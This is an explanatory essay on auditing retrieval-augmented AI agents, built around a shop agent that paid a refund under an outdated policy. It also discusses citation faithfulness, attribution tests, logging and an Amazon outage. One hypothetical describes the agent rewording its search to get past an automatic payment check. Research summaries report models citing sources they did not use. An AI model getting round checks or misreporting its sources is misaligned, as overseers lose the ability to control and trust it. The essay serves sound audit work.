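### Merging the results of several queries

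The shop's software could send several phrasings of each request and merge the lists. If it adds up each passage's scores, this gives the same result as one search with the sum of the query vectors, because q₁·a + q₂·a = (q₁ + q₂)·a. When the phrasings' vectors vary at random around a shared meaning, their differences partly cancel out, so the average of four vectors varies about half as much as a single one.

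Averaging phrasings doesn't help with a near-tie. In the refund example, the two policies swap ranks when the query vector turns by about 0.1 degrees. If rewording typically turns it by 8 degrees, averaging four phrasings reduces that to 4 degrees, and which policy comes second is still nearly random. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the phrasings share, such as using "refund" when the page says "return".

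Keeping the top passages from every list works better here. Suppose each phrasing returns the page on starting a return and one of the two policies, with equal chances. A single query always misses one policy. Four independent phrasings miss one only if they all return the same policy, which happens one time in eight. Using four phrasings requires three more searches and a longer context. Phrasings written by one language model may resemble each other, which would make missing a policy more likely.

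The shop could get a similar benefit from a single query by returning more passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested this on 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Returning five passages instead of two increased the share of questions for which the search found the right paragraph from 72.6% to 83.4%. Answer quality peaked at three passages and then fell, but the test used a small language model that could take in only 512 tokens. A current model would probably perform much better with five passages.

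### Adding keywords or a reranker

Hybrid search, which combines keyword and embedding search, can find passages that embedding search misses, but the gains in accuracy may be small. In *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA*, Astrino (2025) compared each method alone with a hybrid weighted 30% keyword and 70% embedding. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the right passage was in the top ten for 84.0% of questions with keywords, 95.9% with embeddings and 97.4% with the hybrid. On MS MARCO, a set of real web searches, the figures were 48.0%, 60.5% and 62.0%.

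Hybrid search also made one result worse. On MS MARCO, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage fell from 0.315 with embeddings alone to 0.250 with hybrid search. The first correct passage therefore tended to appear lower on the list, which matters if the agent reads only the top two or three passages. Astrino chose the weights by testing ten settings on the same datasets, which may have made hybrid search look slightly better than it would on new data.

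Astrino measured accuracy rather than stability, and hybrid search could make the list more or less sensitive to wording. If the agent replaces "refund period" with "return window", the embeddings may stay fairly close, but the keyword results could change completely because the phrases share no words. If the agent misspells one word of a long query, the correctly spelled words still produce keyword matches. Hybrid search therefore changes which rewordings cause trouble, but nothing here shows that it causes less trouble overall.

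A reranker can reduce the effect of small changes in the first search. If the shop fetches three candidates and a reranker keeps two, both policies reach the reranker whether the query points at 0 degrees or 1 degree. But the reranker also takes the query as input, so different wording can change which two it keeps. It makes the final list steadier only if it is less sensitive to wording than the embedding model, or if it can reliably identify the policy in force.

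The reranker must also use information that the first search did not. Muthyam found that reranking had little effect when it used cosine similarity between embeddings, like the first search. If both stages use the same vectors and score the same candidates, they produce the same order, so the second stage only adds computation.

### Fixing the query or steadying the answer

Zhai and colleagues also tried to make the agent's queries more consistent. At each early step, the agent wrote several sets of queries and kept only the queries that appeared in every set. If no query appeared in every set, it used the first set. In separate tests, the agent had to write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format. The table shows the results on the 20 DeepSearchQA questions used to measure the citation score of 0.62.

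| Change to the agent | Citation variation | Answer variation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Only agreed queries | 0.61 | 0.50 | 32% |
| Structured summaries and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.44 | 36% |
| All of these | 0.43 | 0.38 | 36% |

Keeping only agreed queries made the answers more consistent but barely affected the sources cited. This may be because free-text queries rarely match exactly, so the agent may often have fallen back on the first set. Combining all the changes worked best, reducing average variation across answers, findings and citations by about a third, from 0.69 to 0.47. The gain in accuracy is less certain because it could depend on two or three of the 20 questions. The agent also had to generate extra queries at the early steps.

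Other methods aim for consistent answers but don't try to make the searches match. Fu and colleagues trained an agent to state the goal of each search, check whether the results met it, and reword the query if they didn't. When they altered a word in the first query, this agent's correct answers turned wrong 8.57 percentage points less often than those of Search-R1, an earlier trained agent, using a model of the same size. However, rewording queries may require more searches, and two runs that reach the same answer can leave quite different search records.

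The method in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* trains the language model to give similar answers to paraphrased questions. On Natural Questions, agreement between answers rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. The training used eight high-end GPUs. It did not change the search, so paraphrases would still retrieve different passages. Consistent answers could hide this problem from a shop, since an agent that always allows refunds within 60 days looks reliable even if the shop's actual limit is different.

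A fixed query template is the most direct way to control wording. The shop could have its software search for "refund eligibility period, [product category]" whenever a customer asks for a refund, with the category chosen from a short list. Every request in the same category would then produce the same query, however the customer or the agent phrased it. But if that query retrieves the 2024 policy, every customer in that category gets the old rule, so the shop should test whether each template retrieves the pages it is meant to find.

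Templates suit decisions that the shop can anticipate. They work less well for an unusual complaint, where the agent may need several searches to find out which rule applies. For a rule as short and important as the refund limit, the shop's software could place the current policy in the agent's context every time, so that the agent doesn't need to search for it.

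## When an answer or action is grounded in a document

Suppose the shop had kept the exact list of documents that the agent's search returned on the day of the refund, and both policies were on it. The person in finance would know what the search found, but not which policy, if either, led the agent to approve the refund. People often call an output "grounded" in a document without saying whether the search found the document, the agent named it, or the decision depended on it.

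### Five relations between a passage and an output

The search retrieved a passage if its results included the passage. The software placed the passage in the context if the model processed its text. The agent cited the passage if the output names it as a source. The passage supports the output if its content justifies the output. The output relied on the passage if the output would have been different without it.

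None of these guarantees the next. The table gives four ways in which the agent could have come to approve the refund.

| What happened | Passage | Retrieved | In context | Cited | Supports the approval | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software cut the 2026 policy to save space | 2026 policy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The model answered from its training and cited nothing | 2024 policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
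| The model followed the 2024 policy but cited the 2026 one | 2026 policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| | 2024 policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model answered from its training and cited the 2024 policy | 2024 policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the model followed the 2024 policy but cited the 2026 one, an auditor who checks only the citation will probably conclude that the model misread the 2026 policy. The shop might then pay for a better model when it needed to take down the 2024 page.

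An auditor also has to establish the five relations in different ways. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, points out that software can log which passages an agent used, but a citation is the model's own report and therefore the weakest kind of evidence. Logs don't show support or reliance, so someone has to judge support by comparing texts and usually has to test reliance by experiment.

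Even a log of what the software placed in the context may include text that the model never processed. In one of Muthyam's settings with five passages, the right answer was in the prepared context for 81.8% of questions, but the model's answer matched it exactly for only 19.6%. With three passages, the figures were 76.6% and 49.6%. One explanation Muthyam offers is that the model cut off the end of inputs longer than its limit of 512 tokens. The program that split the documents also counted tokens differently from the model.

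### Checking whether a passage supports a claim

An auditor tests support by checking whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Evaluation software usually does this check with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two common scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct. Citation recall is the share of all statements that have a correct citation.

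Suppose the shop's agent makes four statements to the customer. It says that refunds are available for 60 days and cites the 2024 policy. It explains how to start a return and cites both the page on returns and the irrelevant page on shipping times. It then says, without citing anything, that the money will arrive within five days and that a receipt will come by email. Two of the three citations are correct, so precision is 2/3. Two of the four statements have a correct citation, so recall is 1/2.

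Both scores count the 60-day limit as correctly cited, although it is the one serious mistake in the reply. The 2024 policy does entail that refunds are available for 60 days, but the auditor needs information from outside the passage to find out that the policy is no longer in force. Wang and colleagues similarly say that an auditor can judge support by comparing two texts, but needs to know about authority and timing to judge whether something has invalidated a record.

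The claim itself can also be unclear. Wallat and colleagues give examples in which a model attaches a citation to a single word, such as "novel", so a reader can't be sure which fact the citation is meant to support. If the shop's agent writes only "Yes, that's fine", the auditor has to reconstruct the claim from the customer's message before checking it.

### Removing a passage and running the model again

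To test reliance, an auditor can remove a passage, run the model again and compare the outputs. For a decision with two outcomes, the removal effect of a passage d is

effect(d) = P(approve | all passages) − P(approve | all passages except d)

If the agent approves 90% of the time with both policies in its context and 20% of the time without the 2024 policy, the effect of that policy is 0.7. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines reliance using this kind of difference.

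A longer text has a tiny probability of coming out word for word the same, so Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, compare logarithms instead:

log P(output | all passages) − log P(output | all passages except d)

For the refund, this is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5.

An auditor who can see only the outputs has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs. With ten runs of each version, an estimate of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 0.3. If the agent approves about half the time, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes roughly 200 runs of each version. A single rerun with a different result therefore shows very little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this sampling error by reading the probability that the model assigns to the original output, but this works only if the model's provider reveals it.

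Removal effects are also misleading when passages overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two help pages both state the 60-day limit. Or suppose one page says sale items follow the "outlet terms" and another says the outlet terms allow 60 days. The table gives invented probabilities of approval for each pair of pages.

| Pages in the context | Both state the limit | Each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
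| Both pages | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One page | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither page | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Removal effect of each page | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each page | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When both pages state the limit, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant even though the decision depends on having at least one of them. When the pages have an effect only together, removing either one eliminates the full effect of 0.8, so the two removal effects add up to 1.6, twice the pages' combined effect.

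*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) provides some evidence of the overlap problem in practice. It examined a method that finds the source of an answer by masking parts of a document page one at a time, and discards questions whose source is ambiguous. The method kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared only once on the page, but 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. The second figure comes from just 30 questions.

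The last row of the table uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a passage's effect over all combinations of the other passages. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses it to divide the value of a summary among its sources. The two pages' values add up to their joint effect, but each is 0.4 in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from them whether the pages duplicate each other or are both needed. The separate probabilities would tell the auditor more. The number of combinations also doubles with each added passage, from 32 for five passages to more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents.

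The ContextCite method needs far fewer runs. In each run, typically 32 in total, it leaves out each sentence of the context with probability 1/2 and records how likely the original output is given the remaining sentences. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the output by adding up the scores of the sentences that were kept. The fit sets most scores to zero, which works because an output usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

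Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the method on contexts with hidden malicious instructions. It ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, so it could help an auditor who suspects that someone planted a passage. They warn that the linear model may fail if many sources repeat the same information. Their main tests used small models from 2024.

The paper also warns of a problem that particularly affects agents. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the method may find no source for his age, because the age follows from the previous sentence. Similarly, the shop's agent might write "the limit is 60 days" in its notes and approve the refund several steps later. If the auditor removes the 2024 policy but leaves the note in place, the agent will probably still approve the refund, so the rerun has to start before the agent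 wrote the note.

The result also depends on where the auditor removes the passage from. Suppose the search returned two passages, the 2024 policy and the page on starting a return. Removing the 2024 policy from the context shows what the agent does without any refund rule. Removing it from the collection lets the 2026 policy replace it in the search results, which shows what would have happened if the shop had taken the old page down in time.

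### Replacing a fact in the passage

A passage may state a fact that the model also learned in training. Removing the passage then changes the output little, whether or not the model used it. Replacing the fact with a false one is more informative. If the auditor changes 60 days to 40 in the 2024 policy and the agent then refuses the refund on day 45, it is probably applying the number in the passage.

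In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this kind of test on six small open models, with 800 questions per condition. They looked for a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the new value had used the passages, and one that repeated the old value had answered from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory, depending on the model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 14 billion parameters.

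These rates depend on how believable the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, 8.5% of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures how often a model follows an implausible source. An auditor who wants to know how the agent normally behaves should make the smallest change to the document that would alter the decision.

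About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers contained the altered date, the real date and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The other models' answers almost never did. Today's leading models are far more capable and may detect such changes more often. This would make the test harder to interpret, because a model that detects a change may not behave as it did with the intact source. A shop's private refund limit should be safer to alter than a famous date, since the model is unlikely to have learned the limit in training.

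### How much a citation reveals

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the search retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They contrast this with post-rationalisation, in which a model produces an answer from memory and then looks for a passage that fits it. If a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, a reader can't tell from the output whether the model used the page to produce the answer or found it afterwards.

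The results from Abbas and colleagues suggest that a citation alone is almost no evidence that a model relied on the cited passage. Their four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also found that NLI models did no better than chance at identifying claims from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That explanation works well for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but it doesn't fully explain this test. The researchers had removed the remembered date from every passage, so a reliable support checker should have rejected the claims from memory. For one of the Qwen models, the checker gave those claims a higher average entailment score (0.329) than claims from the passages (0.214).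 It seems to have missed the changed date, which is worrying for the shop because its two policies differ mainly in a number.

Abbas and colleagues compared ten attribution methods. The most accurate kind measures how much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed word. It scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Even 0.79 is too low to act on when few claims come from the model's memory. A detector of that quality might catch 72% of such claims while wrongly flagging 28% of the others. If 8% of all claims came from memory, fewer than one in five flagged claims would be among them.

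Wallat and colleagues tested citations more directly, by trying to change which passage a model cited. They had Command R+, a model designed for RAG, answer questions, then copied a few words from each answer into a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had marked as relevant but not cited.

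The higher figure measures only how often a few planted words led one model to add a citation. Other papers now quote it out of context. *The Deterministic Horizon*, for example, gives it as the share of citations in current RAG systems that models may have added after the fact.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result with a control that had no planted words. When they altered a passage that had been retrieved but not cited, the model moved its citation to that passage for 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set of web questions, with an average of 10.7% over four datasets. Different citation rules may partly explain why this is lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57%. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to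 replace the one originally cited, whereas Command R+ could cite several passages.

The control mattered most when the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for another statement. Without the planted words, the model cited this passage every time, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. With the planted words, it cited the passage in 79 to 90% of the new answers, so this high rate is not strong evidence of post-rationalisation on its own.

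Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that had been trained with rewards for correct answers. None gave more faithful citations than the model they started from, and the test could have detected a difference of about seven percentage points. The researchers gave every model the same passages and turned off the agents' search, so the results may not carry over to agents that choose what to read.

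### How much a different list changes the output

A change in the retrieved documents should matter most when it removes the passage the model needs. Muthyam replaced each retrieved passage with a random one at a fixed probability. When that probability rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with the right paragraph in the search results fell from 71.1% to 56.1%. Exactly correct answers fell from 42.1% to 33.9%, and F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, fell from 0.548 to 0.442. The right paragraph was missing for 15 more questions in every 100, but there were only about eight fewer correct answers. The model would probably have failed on many of the other questions even with the right paragraph.

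Random passages are a mild form of error because, unlike the 2024 policy, they rarely offer a believable wrong answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) summarises earlier research on passages that contradict each other. In that research, models mostly followed whichever passage was most relevant to the query and largely ignored signs of credibility such as the source. Repetition could also act as a tiebreaker between contradictory claims. If both of the shop's policies reach the model, it may therefore follow the one that more closely matches the query, whatever its date. Splitting the 2024 policy into overlapping passages could give it more weight.

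Duplicates may do less harm when the retrieved documents don't contradict each other. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* describes an experiment in which adding an exact copy of a retrieved item did not change how often the answers were correct, but it did shift which sources the model appeared to use.

Two searches that return the same passages in a different order could also lead to different answers. Muthyam cites the 2024 "Lost in the Middle" finding that models sometimes struggle to use information because of where it appears in a long context. Newer models may be less sensitive to position.

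### How much the output varies with the same context

The output can also change when the context stays the same. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) reports running five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the models deterministic, including a temperature of 0. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs of the same task.

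They also report a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. The best score counts a question as correct if the answer was right in any of the ten runs, and the worst counts it only if the answer was right in all ten. These scores overstate the variation an ordinary user would see. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right at least once in ten runs on 94% of questions, and right every time on almost none. The largest gaps were on college mathematics questions, which were hard for the models.

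An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), shows that the variation depends strongly on the task. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of simple navigation questions but 50% of mathematics questions. Its full text was identical across the ten runs for 46% of the navigation questions and none of the mathematics questions. Longer outputs tended to vary more. When the researchers ran a small Llama model on their own processors, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, it gave the same results every time.

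The models in that study are old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 ran the same task three times and succeeded close to 96% of the time in each run. For 33 of the 43 requirements, it produced the same number of valid test cases in all three runs. *EnvPilot* (2026) reports larger differences for an agent that sets up software. Using DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of 0, the agent completed 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks in three trials. Changes in its environment, such as network delays, may have contributed to these differences.

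An auditor should therefore run the unchanged context several times before removing anything. If the agent approves the refund in seven of ten unchanged runs, a single refusal after the 2024 policy is removed is weak evidence that the policy mattered. If it approves in all ten, the same refusal is much stronger evidence.

### Grounding an action

A refund makes no claim that an auditor can check against a passage, so the auditor has to work out what would justify it. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting evidence support an action's precondition, meaning something that must be true before the agent may act.

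For the refund, the preconditions might be that the customer bought the item, that the purchase was recent enough, and that the amount matches the price paid. The 2026 policy gives the 30-day limit, and the order record gives the purchase date and price. No single passage supports or rules out the refund, but together they show that the agent should have refused it, because 45 days is over the limit.

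Each detail of the action may need its own support. A policy could justify a refund but exclude the delivery fee, so an agent that refunded the full amount, including delivery, would have paid too much. An auditor who checks only whether the policy supports a refund would miss the overpayment.

The agent may also explain its action, for example by writing "within the refund period" in the customer's file. The auditor can check that claim against the policy, but it is the model's own account and may not describe what led to the payment. An action can also be justified without an explanation. If the agent had paid on day 20 and written nothing, the 2026 policy would still support the payment.

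Reliance is in some ways easier to test for actions than for answers. The auditor can ignore differences in the wording of emails to the customer and compare whether the agent issued a refund, which tool it called and what details it used, such as the order number and the amount. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) similarly distinguishes variation in what a model generates from variation in how a business process behaves.

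To rerun the agent safely, the auditor has to replace the payment system with a simulation, or each test might pay the customer again. The auditor also has to set the simulated date to the day of the refund, because the purchase is now about 75 days old and even the 2024 policy would rule out a refund. The agent needs the same order record and text it originally received, which the shop has only if it stored them.

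If the agent can search again during the rerun, it may find another copy of the rule. The removal effect then measures how the whole system behaves without the passage, including any new searches. To isolate the passage's effect on the decision, the auditor can hold the results of all other searches fixed, though the agent may then receive results for queries it no longer makes.

Sometimes an action depends on a passage that the agent never saw. Suppose an agent approved a refund after the search returned the 2024 policy but missed the 2026 one. Removing the 2024 policy shows whether the agent relied on it, but not whether the agent would have refused the refund if it had seen both. The auditor can test this by adding the 2026 policy to the original context and running the agent again. If the agent refuses, the refund depended on the failed search, but if it still approves, improving the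 search would not have prevented the refund.

Agents can also have default behaviour that doesn't depend on the retrieved passages. If the model tends to approve small refunds, it may approve one whether its context contains either policy, both or neither. Every removal effect is then close to zero, and the auditor should conclude that the retrieved documents had little influence on the decision, even if the agent cited one of them.

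Little published research measures how often any of this happens. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain from evidence to outcome, and the experiments on citations and replaced facts all used question answering. A refund agent may depend more on its documents than those models did, because it can't have learned a private policy in training, or it may depend on them less if it strongly tends to approve requests. The shop would have to test its own agent to find out.

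## Who is answerable, and why the retrieved documents matter

Even if tests showed that the agent had relied on the 2024 policy, the shop would still have to decide who should answer for the refund. It could be the employee who left the old page up, the team that runs the search, the company that built the agent, or the manager who let it pay refunds without human approval. To decide, the shop needs evidence of what the agent did that day and what information it was using.

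### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. A system is accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and assign responsibility for any violation. It is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do so. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Whether an agent is auditable therefore doesn't depend on whether it follows the rules.

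They divide auditability into five dimensions. The table applies each one to the refund.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Evidence about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent's searches, their results and the payment |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and any human approval |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The purchase date, the refund date and the rule in force |
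| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the customer's request to the payment system |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes to the log |

Retrieved passages matter most directly to action recoverability. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. They describe this action as covered but not recoverable.

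A log of the refund could have the same gap. Suppose the agent searched once, looked up the order, paid the refund and sent an email, and the log mentions all four actions. Its coverage is 100%. An auditor needs the time, tool, query, settings and results to reconstruct the search, but the log has only the time and tool. The search therefore scores 2/5 for fidelity, the share of required details that the log preserves. If the other three actions are complete, average fidelity is still 85%. Both scores look good, but the person in finance can't tell which policy the agent saw.

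Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail that no relevant log entry contains, an auditor can't determine whether the system complied, however many events the log holds. The purchase and refund dates are enough to show that the agent broke the shop's 30-day limit. But if the shop also requires the agent to read the current refund policy before paying, the auditor needs to know which passages the agent received. If the log doesn't record them, nobody can check that rule for any refund the agent has paid.

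Lifecycle coverage matters because the last search may look innocent without the steps before it. The agent may have first found the 2026 policy and tried to pay anyway, but an automatic check blocked the payment. It might then have reworded its search, found the 2024 policy and used the 60-day limit to get past the check. If the log held only the successful attempt, this would look like an ordinary mistake. Nian and colleagues also warn that a missing phase is ambiguous. If the log shows no search, the agent may not have searched, or the software may have failed to record it.

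Their account of responsibility follows a chain of delegation, for example from a user to an agent to a tool to an outside service. The employee who left the 2024 policy online isn't in that chain, because they never asked the agent to do anything. To identify that employee, an auditor has to trace the information as well, from the payment back to a retrieved passage, and from there to the page's owner. Nian and colleagues note that ordinary traces record what each step did but not what it relied on.

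### The argument for recording passages

Nian and colleagues argue for better records of agents' actions in general. A narrower argument for recording retrieved passages has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To assign responsibility for an agent's action, an investigator has to know what the agent acted on.
2. What the agent acted on includes the passages in its context.
3. Running the search again does not reliably recover those passages.
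4. Therefore, the agent's operator has to record them at the time.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because other evidence may show what the agent saw. If the agent wrote "within the 60-day refund period" in the customer's file, it probably saw the 2024 policy, the only page that gives that limit. But an operator can't count on such clues, because the agent may write no explanation or may have taken the 60-day figure from the customer's request.

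The conclusion also assumes that the operator needs to be able to assign responsibility. A shop whose agent can refund at most five pounds might reasonably decide that an occasional unexplained refund costs less than keeping detailed records. The argument is stronger when an agent makes large payments or decides who gets a job.

### When the cause doesn't affect who pays

Suppose the agent had made the opposite mistake and refused a refund on day 20. The 2026 policy allows refunds within 30 days, so the shop owes the customer the money whether the agent read the wrong page, misread the right one or never searched. To claim the refund, the customer needs only a receipt and the policy. Some legal rules similarly make a business liable for an outcome whatever caused it.

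This objection also applies to the main claim in *Auditable Agents*, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The claim is close to true by definition, because Nian and colleagues define accountability as something an auditor can establish from evidence. In the everyday sense, a business is accountable if it has to put its mistakes right, so the shop is accountable for the refusal even if it kept no logs.

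Even after paying the customer, the shop still needs to know the cause to choose the right repair. If it guesses wrong, the next customer may get the same refusal. A rule that makes the shop pay every time, whatever the cause, gives it more reason to find out.

The cause also matters when several companies share the work. The shop might rent its agent from one company and its search service from another. If their contracts divide losses according to whose part failed, the shop has to show which part that was, as well as that the customer got the wrong answer, to recover its money. The first premise therefore holds when people need to find a fault or divide the blame, but not when they only need to compensate the customer.

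### When the agent saw a passage but didn't rely on it

A stored list of passages doesn't prove that the 2024 policy caused the refund. If the shop treated the list as proof, it might blame the page's owner for a payment that the model would have made anyway.

The list of retrieved documents would still narrow the possibilities. If the 2026 policy wasn't in the context, the model can't have misread it. If it was, the search found the right rule, and the shop should look at how the model used it. An auditor also needs the list to test whether the model relied on the documents it was given.

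A missing passage is harder to interpret. If the list contains only the 2024 policy, the search may have missed the 2026 policy, or the 2026 policy may not have been in the index yet. The people who run the search would have to explain the first failure, and whoever updates the index would have to explain the second. To tell which happened, the investigator needs to know what was in the index as well as what the search returned.

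The agent also acts on more than the retrieved passages. A manager might have added "approve refunds under £20 without argument" to its instructions. If the agent then refunded £15, the 2024 policy might have been irrelevant, and an investigator who had only a record of the search would suspect the wrong person. The second premise is true but incomplete, because an investigator also needs the instructions, the conversation and the results of other tools.

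### Whether a later search could replace the record

The third premise describes the finance department's search well, but it isn't true of every search. If the shop had kept a snapshot of the collection and index, along with the agent's exact query, it could probably recover the passages later.

The shop would still have had to save a snapshot of the index at the time, because it can't take one of last month's index today. It would also need a record of anything the software cut before the text reached the model. So if the shop wants to assign responsibility later, it has to keep either the passages or everything it needs to find them again.

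Nian and colleagues similarly argue that investigators in any audit can gather whatever evidence survives but can't add details that nobody captured. Some of the same researchers have developed a method for cases where logs are missing. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor can use to work out which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens correctly. It would not solve the shop's problem, because it identifies the writer but not what the writer had read. An operator also has to set it up before the agents write anything.

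### The cost of keeping records

Recording each search takes little time. Nian and colleagues tested software that checks every tool call before it runs, then stores a signed record of the call and its output. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Members of the same group built the software, so an independent test would be more convincing. The figure also doesn't account for the cost of storage.

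Privacy is a harder problem. Logging the shop's help pages is harmless, but another agent might search customers' emails or medical notes. Each search would then copy personal information into the log, where more people might see it and the company might keep it longer. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection rules requiring companies to keep as little personal data as possible. They suggest redaction, selective recording and limits on access, but have not established which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

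They have also not tested the whole framework on a working system. They tested its parts separately, and all their evidence concerns open-source projects. It is good evidence that agents can keep better records with little loss of speed, but it doesn't show that those records would be enough to settle a real dispute.

### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon had several outages on its retail website. Amazon said one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that "an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This resembles the shop's refund, except that a person, rather than the tool, took the action. At least five people or teams could be answerable for such a mistake.

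| Who | What they may have done wrong | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the wiki page | Left outdated information online | The page's edit history |
| Operator of the index | Served an old copy or ranked the page above a newer one | The search results and the time of the last index update |
| Builder of the tool | Let it give advice without showing the source or date | The text the tool received and the advice it gave |
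| Engineer | Followed the advice without checking it | What the tool displayed and what the engineer did next |
| Manager | Let one person's mistake affect a large system | Access rights, approval rules and guidance on using AI |

Several parties may share the blame. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact. That account attributes the incident to the engineer's team and the safeguards around it. But Amazon also said the advice was inaccurate and the wiki outdated, so the tool's builder and the page's owner may have contributed too.

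The word "inferred" doesn't make clear whether the error was only in the page or also in the tool's reasoning. If the page contained the wrong instruction, an engineer who read it directly might have made the same mistake. If the page correctly described an old system and the tool wrongly applied that description to a new one, the tool's reasoning was also at fault. An investigator could probably tell which happened by comparing the passage with the advice, provided that Amazon had kept both.

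There seems to be no public account of how the tool found the page. It may have used embedding search or keyword search, or the engineer may have given it the page directly, so the case isn't evidence that embedding search failed. If Amazon's account is right, the case does show that an outdated document can contribute to a serious fault through an AI tool.

The *Financial Times* gave a different account of AI's role. It reported four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped shoppers from checking out, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The newspaper had seen two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

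Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also said the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims. The company did not say which incident involved the wiki, so it may not have been the six-hour outage.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The internal document described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's statement covered outages within about a week. A change could also be "GenAI-assisted" without containing AI-written code, if an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. But these differences don't explain why someone deleted the reference. The deletion may have been a correction or an attempt to play down the role of AI, and outsiders can't tell which.

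They also disagree about what Amazon did next. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and said it had updated its internal guidance.

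### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent falls under neither annex, but an agent that searches a company's hiring guidelines and uses them to screen job applicants would probably be high-risk.

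The European Commission's official text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its day-to-day operation.

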